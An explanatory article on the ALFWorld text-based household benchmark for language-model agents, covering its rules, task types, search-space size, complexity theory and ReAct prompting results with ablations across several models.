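# Text-based household planning benchmarks for language-model agents, and what makes them hard

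## What is ALFWorld, and what must an agent do in it?

ALFWorld is a simulated household that an agent explores by reading and writing text. The agent receives a short description of a room and a chore to do in it, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It then types one command at a time until it finishes the chore or reaches the command limit. Since 2022, researchers have used ALFWorld as a standard benchmark to test whether language models can plan and carry out tasks that take many steps.

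The chores are simple, but success rates vary widely between agents. *StateAct* (2024) tested one prompting method with several sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest completed 10 percent of the test tasks and the largest 89 percent. *AutoManual* (2024), a system in which a model writes its own rulebook while practising, reached 97.4 percent with GPT-4-turbo. A claim that ALFWorld is hard should therefore specify which agents fail and what they fail at.

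### Agents, episodes and observations

An agent is a program that reads observations and chooses actions until a task ends, and the agents covered here are built around a language model. An observation is the text that the game prints after each command. An episode is one attempt at one task, from the first observation to success or the limit on commands. The model keeps no memory between commands, so the program around it must put whatever the model needs into the prompt, which is the text the model receives as input. The prompt contains the goal, some instructions, often a solved example, and a record of the episode so far.

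*ARLArena* (2026) includes a typical prompt. It begins with the furniture and appliances in a kitchen, followed by the goal ("put a cool egg in microwave"), the commands valid at that moment, and an instruction to reason before choosing one. The model picked the fridge as the likely place for the egg. It had to guess because the opening description lists the furniture but not its contents.

ALFWorld is partially observable. The agent sees only what is at its current location, so it must search and remember what it found. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal definition. At each step $t$, the environment has a complete state, which in ALFWorld is the position and condition of every object. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$, never the complete state, and chooses its next action from the history $h_t$,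 the ordered record of its observations, actions and rewards so far. The agent's policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that it picks action $a_t$ given that history. In ALFWorld, the first observation contains the room description and the goal, the actions are typed commands, and the agent receives a reward only when it completes the whole goal.

The policy depends on the history because the latest observation is often useless on its own. An empty drawer looks the same to an agent that has just started and to one that has already searched twenty places, but the sensible next move may differ. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), who introduced the benchmark in *ALFWorld*, also trained an agent that received no observations, to test whether memorized routines would be enough. It completed no tasks, but the test used the visual version of the environment, where the full agent completed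 only 10 percent of tasks in new rooms, so the drop was small. Even so, a fixed list of commands cannot work when the objects are in different places each time.

### From a visual simulator to a text game

ALFWorld combines two older systems, *ALFRED* and TextWorld. *ALFRED* (2019) is a benchmark in which an agent sees camera images of a three-dimensional house and acts in small physical steps, such as moving ahead, rotating left, looking down or picking something up. TextWorld is an engine for text-adventure games. Shridhar and colleagues took the rooms and chores from *ALFRED* and used TextWorld to build a matching text game for each one. They intended an agent to learn the logic of a chore quickly in text and then apply it in the visual simulator. Training was faster in text, at 6.1 episodes per second against 0.9 in the visual version. Most later work with language models uses only the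 text version.

The two halves are linked by a shared description in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. PDDL is a formal notation for states, actions, preconditions (what must be true before an action) and effects (what the action changes). A PDDL domain lists the types of thing that exist, the statements that can be true or false of them, and the possible actions. In an example from Planning.wiki, a reference site for the language, building a wall requires that there are bricks on the site and that the foundations are in place. The language's manual, *PDDL*, limits the notation to the "physics" of a domain, which excludes advice about which action to try first.

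A state is a collection of true statements. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, the player is at the microwave, a mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed, and the microwave can be opened. The command to open it replaces "closed" with "open" and changes nothing else. The engine's planning program, Fast Downward, keeps this list of facts up to date. A text generator then uses templates to turn the relevant facts into sentences, which the agent reads without seeing the list itself.

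The text version leaves out vision, motor control and object size. The game correctly names every visible object, "go to microwave 1" takes one command from anywhere in the room, and a large pot will fit in a small microwave. Shridhar and colleagues also dropped the ALFRED tasks that involve slicing food or using a portable container, such as putting a spoon in a bowl and carrying the bowl to a table. BUTLER, the agent they trained, completed 83 percent of the heating tasks in new rooms when it played them as text, but 16 percent in the visual simulator. A high ALFWorld score is therefore evidence of how well an agent searches, remembers and orders steps, but little evidence of whether a robot could do the job.

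The text game is harder than ALFRED, its source, in one respect. ALFWorld gives the agent only the goal, while ALFRED also includes step-by-step directions that people wrote for each task (turn left, walk across the room, pick up the spoon).

### Six kinds of chore

The games fall into six types. The table gives the number of games of each type and one of the two standard wordings of its goal.

| Task type | Example of a goal | Training games | Test games, seen rooms | Test games, unseen rooms |
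|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | put some spraybottle on garbagecan | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in light | examine the alarmclock with the desklamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean and place | put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat and place | heat some mug and put it in cabinet | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool and place | put a cool egg in microwave | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick two and place | find two remotecontrol and put them in armchair | 813 | 24 | 17 |
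| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The "seen" games take place in rooms that also appear in training, but with objects in different places and quantities. The "unseen" games use rooms that never appear in training, with different furniture and layouts. ALFRED supplies 120 rooms, thirty each of kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. The distinction matters less for a language model that hasn't been trained on ALFWorld, since every room is new to it. The test sets are small, so a single game changes the score on the 134 unseen games by about 0.7 percentage points, and the score on the 23 unseen heating games by more than four.

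An episode succeeds only if the agent meets the whole goal within the step budget, usually 50 commands. ALFRED also has a measure that gives partial credit. If the task is to put a hot potato on the countertop, an agent that puts a cold one there has met one of three conditions and scores a third. The success rate that most ALFWorld studies report gives no partial credit. *ECOS* (2026) describes an episode in which the agent had to heat a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The agent never found a mug and heated a cup instead, so the episode earned nothing.

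A goal names a kind of object, so the agent can use any mug, but the same mug must satisfy every part of the goal. If the goal is a hot mug in the cabinet, a hot mug in the sink and a cold one in the cabinet don't satisfy it.

### Commands, preconditions and "Nothing happens"

A receptacle is anything that can hold objects, such as a drawer, a fridge, a countertop, a toilet or an armchair. Every receptacle and object has a number, as in "cabinet 6" or "mug 3". The agent acts on them with about a dozen commands. *SCOPE* (2026) writes the rules for the main commands as a PDDL domain, with each action matched to one ALFWorld command. The next table gives those rules in English.

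| Command | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| go to a receptacle | the agent is somewhere else | the agent's location |
| open a receptacle | the agent is there; it has a door or lid, now shut | it is open |
| close a receptacle | the agent is there; it is open | it is shut |
| take an object from a receptacle | the agent and the object are both there; nothing shut is in the way; the agent's hands are empty | the agent holds the object |
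| put an object in or on a receptacle | the agent is there and holds the object; nothing shut is in the way | the object is there; the agent's hands are empty |
| clean an object | the agent holds it at a sink | the object is clean |
| heat an object | the agent holds it at a microwave | the object is hot and no longer cool |
| cool an object | the agent holds it at a fridge | the object is cool and no longer hot |
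| use a lamp | the lamp is where the agent is | the lamp is on |

Other commands let the agent look around, examine an object and check what it is carrying. The wording of the commands has changed slightly over the years, and *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) gives its agent both "put" and the newer "move" for setting an object down.

Some of these rules differ from how real kitchens work. The agent can hold only one object at a time, so a chore with two remote controls takes two trips. Heating an object in the text game takes a single command, and the object never leaves the agent's hand, whereas in ALFRED the agent must place the object in the microwave and switch it on. The instructions in *StateFlow* (2024) state that there is no need to open the microwave or put anything in it, and *O3D* (2023) tells its agent not to open the door. Prompts contain such reminders because a model that relies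 on ordinary knowledge of kitchens will tend to open the door anyway. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* lists loops of opening and closing the microwave among the mistakes its agent should avoid.

When a command fails, the game prints "Nothing happens" whether the agent misspelled the object, stood in the wrong place, had its hands full or entered a command that changes nothing. Shridhar and colleagues noted that this reply gives no useful feedback, so the agent has to work out which precondition it missed.

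One way to prevent such failures is to show the agent the admissible actions, the list of commands valid in the current state. This list excludes impossible actions but still includes ones that don't help with the task. The public code that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2021) maintain can supply it at every step of the text game, though BUTLER did not use it. Some later studies include the list in the prompt, and others withhold it. The list can be long. In an example from *SAPO* (2026), an agent standing at a dining table has 38 commands to choose from.

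### The heated-mug task

*AutoManual* records an episode with the goal "heat some mug and put it in cabinet". This episode, the heated-mug task, will be the running example. The agent, built on GPT-4-turbo, writes short programs that issue game commands, and each command counts as a step toward the limit of 50. After every reply, the agent also receives a line stating its location and what it is holding, which the standard game doesn't provide.

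Shridhar and colleagues wrote a rule-based program to demonstrate the tasks. For this type of task, it works through six subgoals in order: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination, and place the object there. They described such programs as relatively straightforward to design.

At the start, the agent knows the names of 29 receptacles: thirteen cabinets, four stove burners, three shelves, and one each of coffee machine, countertop, dining table, drawer, fridge, garbage can, microwave, sink and toaster. It can go to any of them with one command, but it does not know where the mug is or which doors are shut.

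Command 1 is "go to cabinet 1", which works as long as the agent isn't already there. The cabinet is closed. Command 2 opens it, which works because the agent is at the cabinet and the cabinet is shut. It is empty, so the agent has used two steps to rule out one of 29 places. Cabinet 1 will stay open, so the agent can later put an object there without having to open it first.

In commands 3 to 32, the agent repeats this routine. It checks the cabinets in numerical order and then other receptacles, including the drawer, fridge, garbage can and microwave, opening any that are closed. It learns only which places don't contain a mug. A program would keep track of these places automatically, because its code goes through the receptacles in order, but an agent that chooses one command at a time has to reread its own history to know where it has looked.

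The agent finds the mug with command 33, "go to shelf 1". A shelf has no door, so the mug is visible on arrival. The agent takes it with command 34. All the preconditions hold because the agent and mug 1 are both at shelf 1 and the agent's hands are empty.

The agent makes a mistake at command 35, when it tries to heat mug 1 with microwave 1 while still at the shelf. It is holding the mug and the microwave exists, but the game prints "Nothing happens." *Code Models are Zero-shot Precondition Reasoners* (Logeswaran, Sohn and colleagues, 2023) expresses ALFWorld's preconditions as short lines of code, and its line for heating requires only that the microwave be visible to the agent. That scheme counts every receptacle in the opening description as visible, so it would allow heating from across the room. The failed command shows that the stricter rule in *SCOPE*, which requires the agent to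 be at the microwave, is correct.

The agent compared the failure with its location, diagnosed the error correctly and wrote a new plan. With command 36, it goes to the microwave, which is still open from the search, and sees an egg. With command 37, it heats the mug, which the egg does not prevent. It now needs a cabinet, so with command 38 it returns to cabinet 1, which is still open and empty. With command 39, it puts the mug in. All three preconditions are met: the agent is at the cabinet, the mug is in its hand and the door is open. The game reports success with eleven steps left.

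The agent used 33 of its 39 commands to find the mug and five to do the rest of the chore; the other was an error. An agent that already knew the room could have finished in seven: go to the shelf, take the mug, go to the microwave, heat the mug, go to cabinet 1, open it, and put the mug in. This is the task's optimal length, the fewest actions needed to complete it when everything about the room is known. *StateAct* points out that optimal length is an unreliable standard for an agent that has to search, because even a competent agent can't go straight to an object whose location it doesn't know.

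How long the search takes depends on luck and on the order in which the agent checks the receptacles. In one of the solved examples in the *StateAct* prompt, the task is to put a hot apple in the fridge, in a kitchen with the same list of 29 receptacles. The opening thought lists likely places for an apple, starting with the fridge and the dining table. The apple is on the dining table, and the episode takes eight commands. This example was meant for a model to copy, so it may well be tidier than most. Starting the search for a mug in the cabinets was reasonable, since the mug is in cabinet 6 in a kitchen from *State-OPD* (2026).

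The *AutoManual* agent would have succeeded wherever the mug was on its list of places. If the mug had been in the last place, the coffee machine, the same sequence with the same mistake would have ended at command 48. But some studies allow only 30 steps, and under that limit the episode would have ended before the agent saw a mug.

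## Why is a simple chore a large search problem?

An agent that knew the kitchen could finish the heated-mug task in seven commands, but the *AutoManual* agent needed 39. The search problem is large because the room can be in a huge number of states, the agent can type a huge number of command sequences, and it can't see where the mug is. Despite the many possible states and sequences, in practice most of the commands in a long episode are for finding things.

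### How many states can a kitchen be in?

A kitchen with 25 receptacles and ten movable objects has $25^{10}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$, possible arrangements, because each object can be in any receptacle regardless of where the others are.

That figure counts only the objects' positions. The agent can also stand at any of the 25 receptacles. If fifteen of them have doors, the doors can be open or shut in $2^{15}$ ways. Each object can be hot, cool or neither, and clean or not, which makes six conditions per object and $6^{10}$ for all ten. Multiplying all of these together, including the positions, gives about $4.7 \times 10^{27}$ states. The true number is lower, since some objects can't be heated or washed, but still far too large for a computer to list every state.

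A planner doesn't have to list all these states, because almost all of them differ only in facts irrelevant to the chore, such as which drawer the fork is in. If the chore is to heat a mug and put it away, a planner can track just the mug and the agent. The mug is in one of 25 receptacles or in the agent's hand, the agent is in one of 25 places, and the mug is hot, cool or neither. That makes $26 \times 25 \times 3 = 1{,}950$ states, leaving doors aside. With two remote controls to move instead of one mug, the number is about 17,000. A laptop can search either set almost instantly if the location of every object is given. The planner can identify the relevant objects from the wording of the goal, so this reduction takes no extra work.

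### How many things can the agent try?

If 50 commands are possible at every step, there are $50^6$ sequences of six commands, or about $1.6 \times 10^{10}$. A seventh command raises this to $7.8 \times 10^{11}$. For sequences as long as the 39-command episode, the number is about $10^{66}$. Fifty is a realistic figure. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows a decision with 42 admissible commands, made while the agent is holding an unwashed butter knife.

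These numbers overstate the problem too, because many sequences lead to the same state. Opening cabinet 1 and then cabinet 2 leaves the same doors open as doing it in the opposite order. A planner that records the states it has reached never explores one twice, so it explores at most 1,950 relevant states, however many sequences there are. An agent playing the game faces a harder problem than a planner, since it usually can't rewind the game and every poor choice uses up a step.

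Yang and colleagues tested an agent that chose at random from the admissible commands. It solved one of the 134 unseen games within 50 steps, an examine-in-light task. To find where random choice goes wrong, they replayed successful episodes and worked out which commands would have been acceptable at each step. When the right move was to take, clean or put down an object, a random command was acceptable about 4 percent of the time. During the search for an object, the figure was between 48 and 74 percent, because going to any unchecked receptacle counted as acceptable.

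The long list of commands is mainly an obstacle once the agent can see the object. If each choice has a 4 percent chance of being correct, the chance of making five correct choices in a row is about one in ten million. A random agent can retry after a mistake, which improves its odds, though evidently not by much. During the search, almost any new place is a reasonable next choice, but the agent has to keep choosing new places for a long time.

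The problem changes if the agent has to write its commands without a list. One way to build a list is to fill in templates with every name in the room. With 30 objects and 25 receptacles, the template "take object from receptacle" produces 750 commands. The templates for putting, cleaning, heating and cooling each produce another 750, for a total of 3,750. Most of these commands would fail. Shridhar and colleagues tried this approach when they built ALFWorld but abandoned it because some steps produced thousands of commands. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted only commands that were valid at some point in the training games and still found 5,698 different ones.

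Shridhar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its own attempts. Their agent wrote each command one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They put the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at $7.02 \times 10^{-44}$. An agent needs valid commands to finish a chore and receive a reward, so theirs had almost nothing to learn from and made no meaningful progress. They switched to training it on demonstrations.

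That probability describes an agent that knows no English and chooses blindly among roughly 20,700 tokens, ten times in a row, with one right answer each time. It doesn't measure how hard household planning is for a modern language model, which can easily write "take mug 1 from shelf 1" after reading one solved example. Showing the agent the admissible actions removes the problem of composing a valid command altogether. However, when Shridhar and colleagues gave their agent such a list during training, it quickly overfitted to the training games and didn't learn the preconditions of its actions.

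### How long does it take to find something?

Suppose that the mug is equally likely to be in any of the 25 receptacles, and the agent checks them one by one without repeating itself. It may find the mug on the first visit, the second, or any other up to the twenty-fifth, all with the same probability. The average is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \cdots + 25}{25} = 13 \text{ visits.}$$

Closed doors lengthen the search because the agent needs one command to reach a shut receptacle and another to open it. On average, it will have to open slightly more than half of the doors before it finds the mug. With fifteen doors, the expected number of commands rises from 13 to about 21. Searching the whole room would take 40.

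The length of the search also depends on how many suitable objects the room has. If any of three mugs in three different receptacles will do, the expected number of visits drops from 13 to 6.5. If a chore calls for two objects and the room has only two, the agent must find both, which takes about 17 visits on average.

Ordinary knowledge about homes can save much of this effort. A desk lamp, for instance, is probably on a desk, a shelf or a dresser. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the practice of having a model write thoughts between its actions, describes the need to guess likely locations as a challenge built into ALFWorld. The paper considers this challenge a good fit for language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about where people keep things.

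Suppose an agent can name five receptacles that together have an 80 percent chance of holding the mug. If it checks those first, it needs three visits on average when the mug is in one of them and 15.5 when it isn't. The overall average is 5.5 visits, compared with 13 for a blind search.

Such knowledge does not always lead the agent to the right place first. The heated mug was on a shelf, but the agent had sensibly started with the cabinets. A model may also fail to use what it knows. Yang and colleagues tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. At some search steps, the task description named an object or place that was no help at that step. In the unseen games, Jev made an acceptable choice at 34 percent of these steps, compared with 55 percent for random choice. In the seen games, the figures were 50 percent for Jev and 55 percent for random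 choice.

### Does complexity theory show that the chores are hard?

Planning is extremely hard in general, as Tom Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994). (STRIPS is an older planning notation on which PDDL builds.) He studied problems with a finite list of true-or-false facts, a known starting state, a goal, and actions that have preconditions and effects. Deciding whether such a problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete, and only severe restrictions on the actions and goals make it easier.

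PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, in any amount of time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that no such method exists.

A problem with a short description can require a very long plan, which is one source of the difficulty. With $n$ true-or-false facts there are up to $2^n$ states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. For example, the rules of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle fit in a sentence or two, but moving 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

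Hidden information also makes planning harder. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) analyzes decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. A computer can find the best policy in a reasonable time if the agent sees the complete state. But if the agent sees only part of the state and has a limited number of steps, deciding whether any policy does well enough is PSPACE-complete. The best action can then depend on everything the agent has seen so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

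ALFWorld has both features, since PDDL rules define its games and the agent sees only part of the room. But these complexity results describe how the work grows in the worst case across a whole class of problems, including some very contrived ones. They don't apply to any fixed set of 134 games, and they don't mean that putting away a mug is PSPACE-hard. An intractable class can still contain many easy problems, and there are good reasons to think these chores are among them.

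The plans are short, and mistakes are usually reversible. Li and colleagues contrast ALFWorld with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid and can't pull them. Pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. In ALFWorld, an agent that puts the mug in the wrong cabinet can generally take it out again, so the mistake adds a few steps.

The hidden information is also simple, because each visit either reveals the mug or rules out one place, and nothing moves unless the agent moves it. If every visit takes the same number of steps, the best way to search is to check the most likely places first. The agent can do this with a list of the places it has already checked, without weighing an exponential number of histories.

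A short hand-written program can do most of the chores, which is the best evidence that they are manageable. Yang and colleagues ran ALFWorld's rule-based expert, which follows fixed subgoals and searches for each object using a table of where objects of that kind usually are. It solved 122 of the 134 unseen games within 60 steps (91 percent) and 116 of the 140 seen games (83 percent). It contains no language model and never compares alternative plans.

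This comparison somewhat overstates the program's ability. A programmer supplied the subgoals, and the table comes with ALFWorld, so the table fits these rooms better than general knowledge of kitchens would. The program also had ten more steps than most studies allow. Even with those advantages, it left 36 games unfinished. Still, the complexity of planning in general can't explain why an agent fails most of the chores.

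### Do the chores really take more than 50 steps?

Yao and colleagues wrote that a task can involve more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps, but the plans themselves are shorter. The table shows the usual minimum number of steps for each type of chore, assuming that the agent knows where everything is and all the doors are open.

| Chore | Commands needed | Total |
|---|---|---|
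| Pick and place | go, take, go, put | 4 |
| Examine in light | go, take, go, use lamp | 4 |
| Clean, heat or cool, then place | go, take, go, treat the object, go, put | 6 |
| Pick two and place | go, take, go, put, then the same again | 8 |

Each closed door along the way adds a command, which is why the shortest solution to the heated-mug task takes seven commands. A convenient layout, such as a book lying right beside the lamp, can remove one command.

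Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, use almost the same divisions when they sort the tasks by optimal length. Short tasks need at most four commands, medium tasks five to seven, and long tasks more than seven. Each agent's success rate on the long tasks is identical to its success rate on the two-object chores, so they seem to have grouped the tasks by type of chore rather than calculating a length for each game. Even the long tasks can be done in about eight commands, far fewer than 50.

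Actual episodes are longer. Li and colleagues report that, excluding two-object chores, the demonstrations that come with ALFWorld have a median of 14 actions and a 90th percentile of about 33. That median is more than twice what most of these chores require, presumably because the demonstrations include searching, though they aren't necessarily optimal. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the expert had not finished 12 of the unseen games after 60 steps, although it may have been stuck in some of them.

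Yao and colleagues are right that an expert can need more than 50 steps, but only in the slowest cases. Most of the extra steps are searches, as in the heated-mug episode.

An agent that has learned where to look can come close to the minimum. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a small trained model (1.5 billion parameters) averaged 8.65 steps in the ALFWorld episodes it completed. This average understates the length of a typical attempt because it excludes failures, which are likely to involve long searches when the agent can't find an object. Even so, a model that routinely checked a dozen receptacles before finding the object couldn't average fewer than nine steps.

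### What is left once the task has subgoals?

Dividing a task into subgoals gets rid of most of the command sequences. Consider the seven commands of the heated-mug task, with 50 options at each step. An agent that treats them as one problem faces $50^7$ sequences, or about $7.8 \times 10^{11}$. Now split them into picking up the mug (two commands), heating it (two) and putting it in the cabinet (three). The agent can solve each part before starting on the next, so the numbers add up instead of multiplying:

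$$50^2 + 50^2 + 50^3 = 130{,}000.$$

That is about six million times fewer. An agent that knows the preconditions barely needs to search even these. It must be at the microwave to heat the mug, so it goes there.

This works only if the parts are fairly independent. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that once an agent reaches a subgoal, what happens next depends mainly on the current state and hardly at all on how the agent got there. In their example, how the agent found an object no longer matters once it has picked the object up. They acknowledge that the assumption is only approximate when resources or time limits carry over from one part to the next.

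In ALFWorld, the remaining step budget and what the agent has learned about the room carry over from one subgoal to the next. The *AutoManual* agent knew from its search that cabinet 1 was open and empty, so it went straight back to it. In a two-object chore, an agent that saw the second remote control while looking for the first shouldn't have to search for it later.

The agent also has to come up with the subgoals, which the hand-written program got from its programmer. Language models sometimes skip or reorder these steps, even when the goal strongly implies them, as "hot" implies heating something. Planning researchers use the term *landmark* for a condition that every successful plan must meet at some point, such as holding the mug. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 1,040 planning questions to models from three families. Their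 statistical analysis pointed to two separate abilities. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first, judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, but barely improved the second, judging which states are reachable and which landmarks a plan must pass through. The largest models had 27 billion parameters and the questions weren't about household chores, so this is only weak evidence about ALFWorld, where the landmarks are few and fairly obvious.

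Knowing the subgoals doesn't help the agent find the mug. Once the agent sees it, the heating chore takes six more commands if the cabinet is shut. A budget of 50 leaves 44 commands for the search, and checking all 25 receptacles in the kitchen takes 40, so an agent that searches blindly but makes no mistakes will always succeed. But Wang and colleagues stop their episodes after 30 steps, which leaves 24 commands for the search. That is enough to check about fifteen receptacles, and the same agent would succeed only about 60 percent of the time. If it could name five places that together had an 80 percent chance of holding the mug, its success rate would rise to about 90 percent. Finding and moving two objects by blind search would take about 34 commands on average, which exceeds the 30-step limit.

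Raising the step limit helps only if the agent uses the extra steps well. Li and colleagues left the two-object chores out of their study because their model, after training on demonstrations, completed fewer than 10 percent of them even with a limit of 150 steps. That would be enough to search the 25-receptacle kitchen more than three times, so a shortage of steps can't explain most of those failures.

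## What is ReAct prompting, and does its success come from reasoning?

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is a way of prompting a language model to write thoughts between its actions. A thought can be a plan, a guess about where a mug is, or a reminder of the next subgoal. In 2022, Yao and colleagues used ReAct to complete up to 71 percent of ALFWorld's unseen games with a model they hadn't trained on the benchmark. Later studies often use a ReAct agent as a baseline.

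Yao and colleagues attributed much of ReAct's success to the thoughts, but later evidence is mixed. Some models do better without them, and the older models that researchers have examined most closely also depended heavily on seeing a solved example of the same type of chore.

### How can a thought help if it changes nothing in the house?

An ALFWorld agent normally chooses from a set of actions $A$, the commands that the game accepts. Its choice depends on the history of the episode, which Yao and colleagues call the context and write as $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. ReAct adds a second set, $L$, which contains every piece of text that the model could write:

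$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

If the agent chooses a command from $A$, the game carries it out and prints an observation. If the agent writes a thought from $L$, the thought is added to the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, but nothing in the house changes and the agent gets no new information about the room. In ALFWorld, a thought is a line that begins with "think:", and the game always replies "OK."

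The thought can still affect what happens next, because a language model chooses each command by continuing the text in front of it. If the latest line says that the agent has the lettuce and must now wash it at the sink, "go to sinkbasin 1" is an obvious continuation. Without that line, the model has to work out the same thing from a long list of observations when it picks a command. *ReflAct* (2025) measured the effect in Llama-3.1-8B on all 134 unseen games. The entropy of the model's choice, which is high when the probability is spread over many commands, averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. The model was therefore more certain of its choices with thoughts, though that doesn't necessarily make the choices better.

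The model learns the format from exemplars, which are solved example tasks in the prompt. In one exemplar, the agent must put a clean lettuce on the dining table in a kitchen with 29 receptacles. In its first thought, the agent plans to find and take a lettuce, clean it at the sink, and put it on the table. In its second, it lists likely places for a lettuce, starting with the fridge and the dining table. It then opens the fridge, finds no lettuce, and sees one on the dining table. From then on, it writes a short thought after each completed step to name the next subgoal. The exemplar has eight commands and five thoughts.

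People wrote these thoughts by hand and kept them sparse. For question answering, Yao and colleagues put a thought before every action. An ALFWorld episode has many routine actions, so there they let the model decide when to write a thought.

The agent also learns things from the exemplars that have nothing to do with thoughts. The instructions are one sentence asking the model to interact with a household. They don't list the commands, so the agent has to learn the wording of each one from the exemplars. The prompt's two exemplars show the same type of chore as the game, so an agent that has to clean something has just read two episodes in which someone finds an object, takes it to the sink, washes it and puts it away.

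### What did the original test find?

Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on the 134 unseen games. They wrote thoughts for three training episodes of each type of chore. Each prompt contained two of the three episodes, in either order, which gave six prompts per type. For comparison, they removed the thoughts from the same episodes to make action-only prompts, which they called Act.

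| Chore | Act, best of 6 (%) | ReAct, average (%) | ReAct, best of 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 88 | 65 | 92 |
| Examine in light | 72 | 55 | 78 |
| Clean and place | 42 | 39 | 58 |
| Heat and place | 74 | 83 | 96 |
| Cool and place | 67 | 76 | 86 |
| Pick two and place | 41 | 24 | 41 |
| All | 45 | 57 | 71 |

BUTLER, the agent that Shridhar and colleagues had trained on demonstrations, completed 37 percent in the best of eight trials. Even the worst ReAct prompt did better, at 48 percent. In a footnote, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that Micheli and Fleuret had already got much better results than BUTLER's in 2021 by training GPT-2, a far smaller language model, on ALFWorld's training games. They left that agent out of the comparison because it had trained on all the task types together.

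The comparison with Act is more informative because both methods use the same model and example episodes. ReAct did better in all six pairs of trials, by a relative margin of 62 percent on average. This implies an average success rate of about 35 percent for Act, compared with 57 percent for ReAct.

The best scores are harder to interpret. Weighted by the number of games, the Act scores for the individual chores average 63 percent, well above the 45 percent in the bottom row. This is probably because each chore's figure comes from the best prompt for that chore, while the bottom row comes from the best single trial. The same calculation gives ReAct 75 percent. Since every chore has its own prompts, it would be reasonable to choose the best prompt for each, which would shrink the gap between the methods from 26 points to 12. Picking prompts by their test scores also inflates both methods'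 results.

ReAct did poorly on two-object chores, averaging 24 percent. Its best score of 41 percent (seven of the 17 games) was no better than Act's. These chores are mostly the simplest chore done twice, and ReAct completed that simplest chore 65 percent of the time.

Yao and colleagues found that, without thoughts, the agent failed to divide goals into subgoals or lost track of the state of the room. In their example, the agent has to put a clean knife on a countertop. The Act agent found a knife with its second command and picked it up. It then tried to wash the knife at a countertop, and the game printed "Nothing happens." It never went to the sink, but kept moving among the three countertops, where it tried to take another knife while holding the first, to take the knife it already held, and to wash that knife again.

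The ReAct agent finished the same game in 16 commands. In this game, its thoughts helped it order the steps but didn't help it find anything. After it picked up the knife, it wrote that it needed to go to the sink, and it went there. Its search was much worse than Act's. An opening thought listed the cabinets and drawers as the first places to look, and the agent visited six closed ones without opening any. It came across the knife on an open countertop with its eleventh command.

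The content of the thoughts also mattered. In a variant called ReAct-IM, modelled on the earlier robotics system Inner Monologue, the exemplars contained many thoughts, but these only restated the goal or the current subgoal. They didn't cover when a subgoal was complete, what the next one should be or where to look. This agent's success rate averaged 48 percent, nine points below ReAct's, though it did better on cleaning tasks (59 percent against 39). In the knife game, it wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife", picked up a dirty one, and put it on the countertop without washing it. It then kept trying to put down a knife it was no longer holding.

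Yao and colleagues also edited an agent's thoughts partway through a failed episode, deleting a false statement from one and adding hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. This shows that the content of a thought can change what the agent does. It doesn't show that PaLM reasons well by itself, because this is a single episode and the hints came from a person.

### What happens if the thoughts are moved, garbled or removed?

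Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), at Arizona State University, doubted that the thoughts explained ReAct's success. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, they changed one part of the exemplars at a time and kept the games the same. The journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added action-only prompts and more models.

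They changed the thoughts in several ways:

- **Thoughts at the start.** They gathered all the thoughts in an exemplar into one long thought before the first command. "Now I find a spraybottle" became "Once I find a spraybottle".
- **Generic plan.** They also replaced the names in that long thought with phrases such as "the object" and "the desired location".
- **Placebo.** Every thought became an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step.
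- **Reversed order.** They reversed the order of the subgoals within each thought.
- **Mistakes.** They inserted two invalid commands, each followed by "Nothing happens". The printed example of this prompt has no thoughts, so it is really an action-only prompt with mistakes added.
- **Explained mistakes.** They inserted the same kind of mistakes, each followed by a thought explaining what went wrong.

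The table gives the success rates from the journal version, in percent. The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 unseen games. To save money, the researchers ran GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on only 60 games, ten of each type.

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
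| Act (no thoughts) | 34.3 | 44 | not tested | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Generic plan | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |
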